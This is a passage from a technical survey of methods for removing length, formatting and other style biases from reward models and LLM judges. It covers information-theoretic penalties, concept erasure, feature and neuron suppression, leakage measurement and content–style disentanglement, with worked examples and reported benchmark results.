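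Rank correlations are zero here too, because they detect only a general rise or fall. ODIN's low rank correlations therefore don't rule out such a curve. Zhao and colleagues' small network would detect it, since it can fit a curve to the relation between length and reward.

### DIR: limiting mutual information

Mutual information is zero only when two quantities are independent, so in principle it can detect any kind of dependence. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a method called DIR. The goal is for the reward model's preference to contain as much information as possible about the two responses and as little as possible about a nuisance label $b$, such as which response is longer.

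Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly, so they use bounds. Minimising the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss raises a lower bound on the first. For the second, let $H$ be the reward model's internal representation of the pair. The preference depends on the text only through $H$, so it can't contain more information about $b$ than $H$ does. A small classifier $q$ learns to predict $b$ from $H$, and its probabilities give an estimate of that information:

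$$\hat I=\mathbb{E}_{p(H,b)}[\log q(b\mid H)]-\mathbb{E}_{p(H)p(b)}[\log q(b\mid H)].$$

The first term uses the true labels, and the second uses labels drawn at random from the data. Suppose the two labels are equally common. For every pair, the classifier gives one label a probability of 0.9, and that label is correct 90% of the time. The first term is then $0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1=-0.33$, the second is −1.20, and the estimate is 0.88. The actual mutual information is 0.37, so the estimate is a valid but loose upper bound.

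The bound holds only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. A classifier that has learned nothing and always outputs 0.5 gives an estimate of zero, even if $H$ contains a lot of information about the nuisance. Li and colleagues therefore update the classifier before each update of the reward model. This is close to adversarial training and has the same weakness. As printed, their debiasing loss has the wrong sign and would train the model to store the nuisance, but the results suggest this is a misprint.

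DIR would also miss the U-shaped curve. Li and colleagues criticise earlier methods for removing only linear correlations, but DIR reduces length to a yes-or-no label for which response is longer. Suppose responses of length 100, 200 and 300 score 2, 0 and 2. The longer response then loses when the lengths are 100 and 200, wins when they are 200 and 300, and ties when they are 100 and 300. If these pairs are equally common, knowing which response is longer doesn't help predict the preference, so the mutual information between the label and the preference is already zero.

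In their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. RM-Bench presents good and bad responses in the same three styles, so most of the remaining correlation is probably bias. Increasing the weight of the debiasing term tenfold raised accuracy on hard comparisons from 47.9% to 64.4%, but lowered it from 73.6% to 71.3% on normal comparisons and from 88.9% to 74.9% on easy ones. The model relied less on style but did not get better at recognising content. The larger weight also greatly reduced accuracy on RewardBench.

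DIR worked better on planted biases. After training on data in which about 2% of pairs falsely favoured bold text or lists, an ordinary reward model scored the bold version of a response higher 89.0% of the time and the list version higher 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. Li and colleagues also planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 40% of the training data, mostly in chosen responses. When they added it to the rejected test responses, accuracy was 82.6% with ordinary training and 88.6% with DIR. Removing length at the same time lowered DIR's accuracy to 84.4%, so removing two nuisances together can weaken the removal of each.

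### Nullspace projection and LEACE

Concept erasure can work on a finished model. It edits the internal vectors so that a given class of predictors can no longer read an attribute from them. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and then removes the direction $w$ that the classifier used. If $w$ has length 1, the edit is

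$$h\leftarrow h-(w^\top h)\,w.$$

A new classifier may still find the attribute in what remains, so the procedure repeats until linear classifiers fail.

In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues derive a way to remove a known nuisance in one step. They prove that no linear predictor of the nuisance can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average vector. If the classes are long and short responses, both must have the same average vector.

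One half of the proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss on that class's average vector. If all classes have the same average vector, the predictor can do no better than if every response had that vector, so it can't beat the best constant guess. The other half shows that if the averages differ, a linear predictor can use the difference to reduce the standard classification loss.

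Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the average squared distance:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $P$ selects the directions that vary with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

An example from the paper, reinterpreted here so that its numbers describe responses, shows why the choice of edit matters. The first number in each vector is +1 if the response is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The second number is the first number plus 1 if the response is long, or the first number minus 1 if it is short.

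| Response | Original | One nullspace step | Second number deleted | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Short, correct | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Long, wrong | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Short, wrong | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The original averages are (0, 1) for long responses and (0, −1) for short ones. A linear classifier can tell long from short perfectly by subtracting the first number from the second, so nullspace projection removes that direction first. The averages are then (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), which still differ. A second step removes the only remaining direction, which erases correctness along with length.

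Deleting the second number makes the averages equal, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE achieves the same with a change of 1 by replacing the second number with the first. Suppose an existing reward head outputs the second number as its score, which originally gives equal credit for correctness and length. After deletion, every response scores 0, while after LEACE, correct responses score 1 and wrong ones −1, whatever their length.

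Nullspace projection also removes many dimensions in real models. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase part-of-speech information from BERT's representations, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common class. LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

### What equal averages leave behind

Most reward models compute the score as a linear function of the last internal vector. If LEACE edits that vector to remove length, long and short responses receive the same average reward on the data used to fit the edit. But reward models are used to rank responses, and equal averages don't guarantee neutral rankings. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative about the erased attribute when measured by pairwise ranking. Suppose four long responses score −3, 1, 1 and 1, and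 all short ones score 0. Both averages are 0, but a randomly chosen long response beats a short one 75% of the time.

LEACE equalises group averages over the whole dataset, so groups can still differ within a class, as women and men in the same profession might. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase gender from vectors representing short biographies, then predicted each person's profession from the vectors. A typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore studies a constraint that applies within each class of the main task. For a reward model, this would mean equalising long and short responses of the same quality, which would avoid erasing a real difference in quality between long and short responses.

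Nonlinear predictors can recover more than linear ones. If one entry of the vector is +1 or −1 equally often for long responses and always 0 for short ones, its average is 0 for both, but squaring it reveals which responses are long. This matters most when a developer edits an early layer, because the later layers are nonlinear and can do the equivalent of squaring. LEACE's developers suspect that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear predictor without damaging other information, unless the person making the edit knows in detail how the data arose.

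Work on nonlinear erasure has since advanced, though *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the problem as largely open. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much other information can survive when an edit removes an attribute completely, and gives an edit guaranteed to do so. The guarantee requires a representation with finitely many possible values and a good estimate of how often each occurs, which is hard to get from little data.

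Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove nonlinear dependence gradually and track how much useful information is lost. The loss is smaller for representations from more capable models, which separate attributes more cleanly. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) argues that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees. It proves that an encoder protects against nonlinear predictors if its output is independent of the attribute and a decoder can rebuild the original vector from that output and the attribute. Independence is still difficult to reach in training.

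### Deleting a direction from a reward model

Fein and colleagues apply a simple form of linear erasure to finished reward models. They collect pairs of inputs that differ mainly in the nuisance, such as a correct solution and a padded version of it. They average the last-layer vectors of each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$, and the reward model then scores

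$$h_{\text{null}}=h-\alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p,$$

with $\alpha=1$ for complete removal. For several nuisances, they first make the directions perpendicular to one another. In the example above, this method would delete the second number, so it can remove credit for content that shares a direction with the nuisance.

The table shows three biases before and after the edit, with position measured on mathematics questions.

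| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct answer is padded (%) | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Variation with answer position (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7 → 46.6 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 27.7 → 4.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5 → 75.9 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 17.2 → 16.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0 → 81.4 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 7.8 → 6.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2 → 75.5 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 10.8 → 7.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7 → 69.8 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 7.6 → 7.7 |

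For the four newer models, accuracy on unpadded answers changed by less than one point, so most of the gap between padded and unpadded answers closed. DeBERTa's fall to 46.6% can also be counted as a success, because its high score had come from a preference for long answers and it couldn't judge the mathematics. The correction for hedging was the most consistent. Position bias shrank clearly in DeBERTa and slightly in two others. On the broad benchmark RewardBench 2, removing the length direction lowered average accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

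The edit failed for sycophancy because agreeing with the user is sometimes right. On one set of questions, the edit cut how often Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted a user's wrong answer from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model was wrong and the user was right, the edit also cut how often the model accepted the user's answer, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In AllenAI's model, the edit raised acceptance of wrong answers on mathematics questions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

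The evidence for model style is indirect. Fein and colleagues ran nullspace projection on the representations and checked how well a linear classifier could still separate the groups. One step reduced the classifier's score for length in AllenAI's model from 0.996 to 0.509, where 0.5 means guessing. One step didn't consistently reduce the score for model style, which suggests that the information lies in several directions.

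Their results also show that the verdict depends heavily on how bias is measured. Across all of RewardBench 2, the edit raised the correlation between length and reward in AllenAI's model from 0.37 to 0.44, because the model had previously penalised padding. By ODIN's criterion, this would be a worse bias, even though the model had become better at recognising long correct answers.

When a reward model chooses among 64 responses to one prompt, the correlation between reward and length within that prompt is the one that matters. On chat prompts, the edit reduced the average size of this correlation across the five models from 0.10 to 0.04. An earlier method, which fits a curve to length and subtracts it, cut the correlation across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04 but left the correlation within prompts at 0.12.

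### Suppressing features and neurons

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Single features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, use publicly available autoencoders to find and suppress formatting features without retraining the reward model:

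1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 responses with Markdown formatting and a version of each with only the markup removed.
2. The autoencoders convert the reward model's internal vectors for both versions into features, which the researchers average over the tokens.
3. The researchers rank the features, favouring those whose activation rises strongly and consistently with formatting, and select the top ten.
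4. Whenever the reward model scores a response, they set these ten features to zero, convert the rest back into a vector and pass it to the next layer.

Across six reward models with 8 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons by an average of 7.3 points, and overall performance held steady. Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, and different reward models shared many of them, which makes sense for features that a model can detect from single characters.

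SteerRM guarantees less than LEACE because it removes only what the selected features represent, and formatting may also leave traces elsewhere. The autoencoders come from the underlying language model and reproduce the reward model's vectors well only in the first ten layers. Even there, converting a vector to features and back, with nothing suppressed, changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 on average, so some of the changes in score may come from imperfect reconstruction.

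Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) introduce CIRM in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. The method adjusts individual neurons to target five features: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, they compute its rank correlation with every neuron's activation over 500 benchmark examples. They then fix the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations at their median values, so they no longer respond to the input. This affects fewer than 2% of neurons, mostly in early layers.

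SteerRM compares two versions of the same response, but CIRM relies on correlations across different responses. If better responses tend to be longer, CIRM may select neurons that respond to quality. It would also miss a neuron whose activation has a U-shaped relationship with length.

CIRM had small effects on benchmarks. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, it raised accuracy from 45.7% to 47.6% for a 2-billion-parameter reward model and lowered it from 49.8% to 49.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. A simple penalty per character raised accuracy on these comparisons to 51.3% and 59.6%, but lowered accuracy on easy comparisons by 2.7 and 6.0 points, where CIRM changed it by about half a point. When Shinoda and colleagues used the corrected reward models to label training data for two language models, the language models' length-adjusted win rates rose by 0.4 to 4.4 points.

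Paragraph bias got worse. On pairs where the preferred response had fewer paragraph breaks, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.6% for the smaller reward model and from 75.6% to 74.9% for the larger one. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the corrections for different biases interfere with one another. They chose the number of neurons for all five biases jointly, trying 100 of 16,807 combinations. Long responses usually have more paragraphs, so the same neurons may respond to both features, and adjusting them for one could change how the model treats the other.

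## Measuring how much content leaks through

A blinded view can leak content to a large model but not to a small one, so anyone measuring leakage has to specify which model receives the view. Below, "reader" means that model.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set of models $\mathcal{V}$, such as every version of one network that training could produce. Write $f[x](y)$ for the probability that model $f$ gives to label $y$ after receiving input $x$. The uncertainty that remains about the label is the lowest average loss any model in the set can reach:

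$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big].$$

Usable information is the amount by which the input lowers this uncertainty, where $\varnothing$ stands for an empty input:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X).$$

The set has to include models that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative.

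Suppose each mathematics problem has two solutions in shuffled order, and the solution with the right final number wins 90% of pairs. Without any input, the uncertainty about the winner is 1 bit. A model that can solve every problem gives the right solution a 90% chance and has an average loss of 0.47 bits, so the view contains 0.53 bits of usable information for it. The view contains 0 bits for a model that can't solve any of the problems, and 0.27 bits for one that can solve half of them and can identify which half.

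Mutual information is the special case in which $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function. In the example it is 0.53 bits whichever model the developer plans to use, because a function with unlimited computation can solve the problems. Xu and colleagues compare this to an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, though nobody without the key can use it. Decrypting the message increases the usable information, but no processing can increase the mutual information. Puli and colleagues define a semantic corruption through independence, a stricter standard. A view can fail this standard and still be safe for one small blinded model, but the developer has to check again before using a larger one.

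*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) estimates the quantity by training one model on the inputs and another on empty inputs, then comparing their average losses on new examples. Training rarely finds the best model in the set, so the estimate tends to be too low. Overfitting also lowers it. On SNLI, the estimate began to fall well before accuracy did, because overfitted models lost confidence in the right label before they started predicting the wrong one.

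Shuffling the words of SNLI examples preserved 92–95% of the information BERT could use to predict each label. The hypothesis alone contained about half. Shuffled text would therefore be a poor blinded view for this dataset, since a model trained on it could learn almost everything that an ordinary model learns.

The same method gives a value for each pair, the logarithm of the label's probability with the input minus the logarithm without it. If a blinded model raises the probability of the actual winner from 0.5 to 0.95, the value is 0.93 bits. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the value is −2.32 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that a negative value means the model would have done better to ignore the input. A developer can average these values separately for refusals, mathematics and other response types. Leakage confined to one recognisable type does the most damage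 to a correction, and an overall average could hide it.

Usable information about the label comes from nuisance features as well as content. The newer measure defined in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) has a similar limit because it covers all the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data, whether or not that structure is relevant to the task.

### Comparing the view with the named nuisance

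A developer can compare the blinded model with a model that receives only a specific nuisance variable, such as the lengths of the two responses. If the blinded model does better, it must be using information beyond that variable.

Simply subtracting one result from the other can hide a leak, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) explain for probes in *Conditional probing*. Suppose length alone predicts the winner 65% of the time, which is worth 0.066 bits. The developer cuts both responses to the same number of words, which removes the length signal, but enough content survives to predict the winner 65% of the time. The difference is zero, so the view seems to contain nothing more than length, even though all of its remaining signal comes from content.

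Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the reader both inputs. With $T$ for the blinded view and $z$ for the nuisance, they would compute

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(T\to Y\mid z)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid z)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid z,T).$$

If the two signals in the example are independent given the winner, this comes to 0.060 bits, and the leak is visible.

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on unblinded preference data in *Data Checklist*. The reader was a small language model, and the nuisance was the difference in word count. On SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments ranked by votes, length alone gave 0.066 bits, and the text added another 0.069. On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the figures were 0.037 and 0.079. These figures are baselines for judging blinded views of the same data. If a blinded view of SHP still added 0.069 bits beyond length, the blinding would have hidden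 nothing from this reader. A clean view should add almost nothing.

On SHP, length and text together gave 0.135 bits, but text alone gave only 0.117, even though the text determines the length. Unless the gap is estimation error, the small model didn't count words very accurately. A blinded model may have the same weakness, in which case leaked content could raise its accuracy to that of a length-only model. This is another reason to use the conditional test.

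The test can't show that the remainder is content rather than politeness, jargon or another nuisance that nobody has named. Altering the text to remove a nuisance can also leave evidence of it. Zhang's team repeated the shorter response until both had the same length, and 0.031 bits remained, but the repetition may have revealed which response had been shorter.

### Changing the reader, the pairs or the labels

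A blinded model may fail to use content only because its training went badly, so a developer can check by training a new, stronger model on the same view. Elazar and Goldberg did this with a representation from which the adversary used in training could not recover the hidden information. Xu and colleagues found that switching to a different type of model can be enough to recover such information. They trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from a predictor that weights training examples by their distance, but a two-layer network still recovered the attribute with a score of 0.857, where 0.5 means guessing.

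A stronger reader shows what a larger blinded model might learn from the view, but not that the existing blinded model learned it, so the current correction may still be free of leaked content. The stronger reader may also have found subtler nuisance features, such as patterns typical of a particular language model.

Another test is to train blinded models of several sizes on the same view. If accuracy keeps rising with size, as it did for Shen's blinded experts, content is probably leaking. If accuracy stays flat, the result is less informative, because even the smallest model may already be using all the leaked content, as it could with refusals.

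Pairs that differ in content but match in style give the most direct evidence of a leak. If a blinded model clearly beats 50% on RM-Bench's normal comparisons, it is probably using content, unless the pairs also differ in some other aspect of style. A result near 50% is harder to interpret because a small leak could go unnoticed. With 500 pairs, the standard error is about 2 points. The pairs may also lack the kind of content that leaked. For example, pairs that differ by one wrong word in a physics answer won't show whether a blinded model learned to prefer refusals.

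Finally, a developer can repeat the whole procedure with randomly shuffled labels, which should bring accuracy on new pairs down to chance. If it doesn't, the procedure itself is producing the result, perhaps because the developer chose settings using the test data. Passing this check shows that the original signal is real, but not whether it is content, style or both. The check can also miss duplicate pairs shared by the training and test data, because shuffling gives the two copies unrelated labels.

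### Why a probe may detect the wrong feature

Researchers also use probes to look for content in a blinded model's representation, or for a nuisance feature in a corrected evaluator's representation. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe for one feature can rely on a second feature even when the first is enough for perfect accuracy.

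Their proof concerns linear classifiers trained to maximize the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the closest examples. If the second feature agrees with the label on those examples, using it widens the margin. The invented vectors below illustrate this, with the first number representing correctness and the second representing length.

| Response | Original vector | After removing the probe's direction |
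|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Long, wrong | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Short, correct | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Short, wrong | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The second number alone separates long responses from short ones perfectly, with a margin of 1. Weighting both numbers equally also separates the responses perfectly, with a larger margin of 1.41, so training finds this probe. It measures a mixture of length and correctness.

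Suppose a reward head uses only the first number, so it scores correct responses 1 and wrong ones −1, whatever their length. If a developer removes the probe's direction to erase length, the short correct response scores 2, the long correct and short wrong responses both score 0, and the long wrong response scores −2. The reward ignored length before the removal, but now it favors short responses. Subtracting the group averages, as Fein and colleagues do, would have found the right direction in this case.

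Kumar and colleagues saw similar damage in trained language models. They started with classifiers that didn't use the nuisance, so removing it should not have affected them. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the nuisance, repeated nullspace projection reduced the classifier to guessing whenever negation correlated with the label. Stopping early wasn't safe either, because in an artificial task the classifier had become more dependent on the nuisance than it was at the start by the time its accuracy began to fall.

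A probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret when content and nuisance are correlated. After adversarial training on MultiNLI, probe accuracy for negation fell only to a level set by how often negation and the label agreed, which a probe can reach from the content alone. In the earlier example where the longer response has the better content in 62% of pairs, a probe could still identify the longer response 62% of the time from a representation that encodes content but not length. A weak probe could get the same result from a representation that does encode length.

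Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend testing predictions on the examples where the usual correlation fails. For length, these are pairs where the shorter response is better. Their spuriousness score is

$$\psi(f)=\left|1-\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_f}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}\right|,$$

where both accuracies are for those examples and the clean model has learned from data in which the nuisance never varies. If an evaluator is right on 45% of these pairs and the clean one on 70%, the score is 0.36. The developer needs labels for the nuisance and enough data to train the clean model.

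### Robust predictions and clean representations

Correcting an evaluator's predictions doesn't necessarily remove the nuisance from its representation. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) used a biased partner model to correct BERT models, with methods such as product of experts and debiased focal loss. They then trained linear probes to detect the nuisance in the corrected models. One probe predicted whether every word of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise.

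They used compression to measure how easily a probe could read the nuisance from the representation. Compression is the number of bits needed to record the probe's labels without the representation, divided by the number needed with it, so a higher value means the nuisance is easier to read. The last column of the table shows accuracy on the HANS examples where word overlap is misleading.

| Model trained on MultiNLI | Compression | Accuracy on misleading examples (%) |
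|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts, partner sees word overlap | 4.0 | 65.3 |
| Debiased focal loss, partner sees word overlap | 4.0 | 67.4 |
| Debiased focal loss, small BERT as partner | 4.9 | 74.0 |

The corrected models made better predictions, yet word overlap was easier to read from their representations. It became easier still as Mendelson and Belinkov raised the exponent $\gamma$ in the focal loss from 1 to 4. Robustness and compression, which is higher when the nuisance is easier to read, were positively correlated in six of the seven combinations of dataset and nuisance, though each correlation came from only six to eight models. The exception was negation in MultiNLI, where some corrected models were no more robust even though negation was easier to read. On SNLI, however, two corrected models became more robust while overlap became slightly harder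 to read.

The training objective allows the main model to store the nuisance, because it changes which predictions reduce the loss but doesn't penalise storing it. The model may even have to store it. An evaluator that over-corrects and penalises length, as can happen with an overconfident partner or a high $\gamma$, has to represent length. This might explain the trend, although Mendelson and Belinkov don't test it.

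An evaluator is robust if changing the nuisance leaves its score unchanged, but its representation is clean only if no probe can recover the nuisance from it. For example, a reward head that multiplies length by zero is robust to length even if its input contains the exact word count. Robustness is enough for an evaluator that won't be trained further. A clean representation matters more if someone later trains a new head on biased pairs, since the new head can relearn the bias if the nuisance is still there. Likewise, a probe may find content in a blinded model's representation, but this content affects the correction only if the blinded model's score depends on it.

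### Fifty judges on LLMBar

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) combines several of these controls. It compares the verdicts of 50 open-weight AI judges with the predictions of probes trained on the judges' internal representations. The comparison uses the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one. The table gives agreement with human labels, and figures that involve the judges are averages across them.

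| Source of the prediction | Agreement with human labels (%) |
|---|---|
| Judges' verdicts, averaged over both answer orders | 45.6 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9 |
| Probe | 84.6 |
| Probe after removing nine surface features | 68.6 |
| The same probe with shuffled labels | 50.7 |

The 84.6% accuracy is higher than that of the judges' own verdicts, but a probe could come close to it by learning that the shorter answer usually wins. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore used regression to remove the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, still well above the shuffled-label result, and the probe beat its shuffled-label control for all 50 judges. On a subset balanced for length, a probe was 68.4% accurate, compared with 48.2% for the judges' verdicts.

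The remaining signal probably includes content, but 68.6% could be too high or too low as a measure of it. Regression removes only those effects of measured features that its formula can express. It may also remove content, since the better answer in this benchmark is usually the shorter one.

Results on other benchmarks show that the uncorrected figure depends on length. Across eight benchmarks, the probe's advantage over the raw verdict tended to be larger where length alone predicted the label better (rank correlation 0.90). On JudgeBench, where length predicted the label only 52% of the time, a probe scored 54.0% and the order-averaged verdict 54.5%. Probes also failed when the researchers applied them to a different benchmark without new labels, which suggests they had partly learned patterns specific to one dataset.

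Mukherjee and Sitaram used probes to show that the judges' representations contained information about which answer was better, but they say they haven't shown that the judges used it. Deleting a length direction from the representations removed the length bias but left the judges' agreement with people unchanged, so the deletion didn't bring that information into their verdicts. A blinded model that scores at chance could similarly have content in its representation, and further training might bring that content into its score.

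## When content and style cannot be pulled apart

Better responses are often longer, and how much a developer can achieve by blinding depends on why they are longer.

### Three kinds of entanglement

Style and content may be correlated only because of how the data was collected. Suppose a developer collects most of the good answers from a wordy model and most of the bad ones from a terse model. Longer answers will then tend to win, but a different choice of models could reverse the association. Blinding suits this case because a model that sees only length learns the association, and subtracting its score leaves full credit for content, provided length and content are unrelated once we know which answer won.

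Content can also cause differences in style, as when a more complete answer needs more words. Suppose annotators judge only completeness, and the more complete response wins 80% of pairs and is the longer one in 75%. The longer response then wins 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of pairs, although length did not influence the annotators. A length-only model learns log-odds of $\ln(0.65/0.35)\approx0.62$ for the longer response. In a product of experts, the main evaluator learns the correct log-odds of 1.39 for the more complete response, but also −0.62 for the longer one. If two responses are equally complete, it gives the longer one only a 35% chance of winning, so the correction has introduced a bias against length that the annotators did not have.

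A real evaluator may still use length as a proxy for completeness, in which case some correction is justified. The developer can't determine how much correction from the length-only model, and has to vary length while holding completeness fixed, as Fein and colleagues did by padding correct solutions.

Sometimes people value the style itself, as the readers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study mostly did with lists, and removing it makes the evaluator worse. Blinding can measure how well style predicts the labels, but the labels alone don't show whether the annotators liked the length or were misled by it.

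The influence of style also depends on who labels the answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of forum answers. They then tested how much adding four style features (length, lists, headers and bold text) to the models' scores improved predictions of preference labels from other sources. Predictions improved substantially for labels from GPT-4 and from users of a public chat website, but hardly at all for labels from trained annotators who followed written guidelines. The guidelines may have kept style from misleading the annotators, or may have led them to disregard something that ordinary users want.

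### Why unlabelled text is not enough

Puli and colleagues showed that preference labels alone can't identify the nuisance. Without further assumptions, it is also impossible to separate content from style using the text alone, before deciding which to reward, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

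Suppose two independent quantities, correctness $c$ and wordiness $v$, determine each response, and both follow a standard bell curve. Define

$$u=\frac{c+v}{\sqrt2},\qquad w=\frac{c-v}{\sqrt2}.$$

These two mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A process that starts from $u$ and $w$ can therefore produce exactly the same collection of texts as one that starts from $c$ and $v$. An algorithm given only the texts can't determine which pair generated them, and if it returns $u$ and $w$, both factors mix correctness with wordiness.

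The theorem covers any number of independent factors with any probability density. For each set of factors, infinitely many other sets fit the data equally well, and every factor in those sets depends on every original factor. The proof assumes that the original factors are independent. Content and style seldom are, but Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors.

Real data may have structure that helps an algorithm find the right factors, so the theorem doesn't rule out success in practice. To see whether existing methods had found such structure, the researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods. The random seed and tuning settings affected the results more than the choice of method did. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without labels for the true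 factors.

### Altered copies of a response

One source of extra information is a second copy of each input in which only the style has changed. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, work out when such copies are enough to identify the content. They define content as whatever the alteration always leaves unchanged, and they allow content to influence style.

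Their encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ and its altered copy $\tilde x$ into short vectors, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2-H(g(x)).$$

The first term is smallest when both copies get the same vector, so it penalises the encoder for using any style that the alteration can change. The second term rewards the encoder for spreading its outputs as widely as possible, which prevents it from giving every input the same vector or leaving out part of the content. At the optimum, the vector contains all of the content and none of the style, except style that can be predicted from the content.

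The proof requires content and style to be continuous quantities that determine the input through a smooth, reversible function. Every style feature must also have some chance of changing, and the vector must have exactly as many entries as there are content features. With extra entries, the encoder stores some style as well. Text consists of discrete words, so these conditions can hold only approximately for a reward model trained on rewritten responses.

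The researchers tested the theory on artificial data by predicting content and style from the learned vector. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means none. Content scored at least 0.98 throughout. Style scored 0.07 or less when all the features were independent. It scored 0.37 when content features were related to each other and style features were related to each other, but content and style were still unrelated. The vector must have contained some style information in that case, because content couldn't predict style. When content also influenced style, the style score rose to 0.80. Much of that rise was probably unavoidable, because even a vector containing only content would then predict style, just as a probe can partly predict length from a representation of content alone.

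The choice of alteration also determines what the encoder treats as content. On computer-generated images of animals and other objects, a classifier using the learned vector identified the object with a score of 0.42 when the copies differed only in colour distortion, 0.28 when they differed only in a mild crop, and 0.97 when they differed in both. With one alteration, the encoder could match the copies by features that the alteration didn't change, such as colour in cropped images, and it captured the object's shape poorly. Similarly, if responses are rewritten to vary only in length, the encoder could still treat formatting and flattery as content.

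### Which kind of independence to require

A developer who can't make altered copies of responses can instead require the score to be statistically independent of a nuisance such as length. The requirement can apply across all responses, or separately among winners and among losers. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) show in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the right version depends on how the data arose.

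Their goal is a predictor whose output would stay the same if someone changed the nuisance and left everything else alone. They call this counterfactual invariance. Ordinary data don't contain both versions of each text, so the researchers derive patterns that an invariant predictor must show in the data we do have:

- If the label came first and influenced the text, the prediction must be independent of the nuisance given the label.
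- If the text came first and influenced the label, the prediction must be independent of the nuisance overall. This holds when the nuisance and label share an unobserved cause, but not when someone selected the examples by nuisance and label together.

In preference data, the label can come before or after the text. Annotators compare responses that are already written, but a developer can also set the labels first by prompting a model to write one good response and one deliberately bad one.

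The table compares two invented datasets. Both use the win probabilities from the earlier product-of-experts example, in which a response wins 90% of the time if it is better and longer, and 63% of the time if it is better but shorter. Content and length are independent given the winner in the label-first dataset, and independent before anyone picks a winner in the text-first dataset.

| | Label first (%) | Text first (%) |
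|---|---|---|
| Longer response has the better content, all pairs | 62 | 50 |
| Winner has the better content, when the winner is longer | 80 | 71 |
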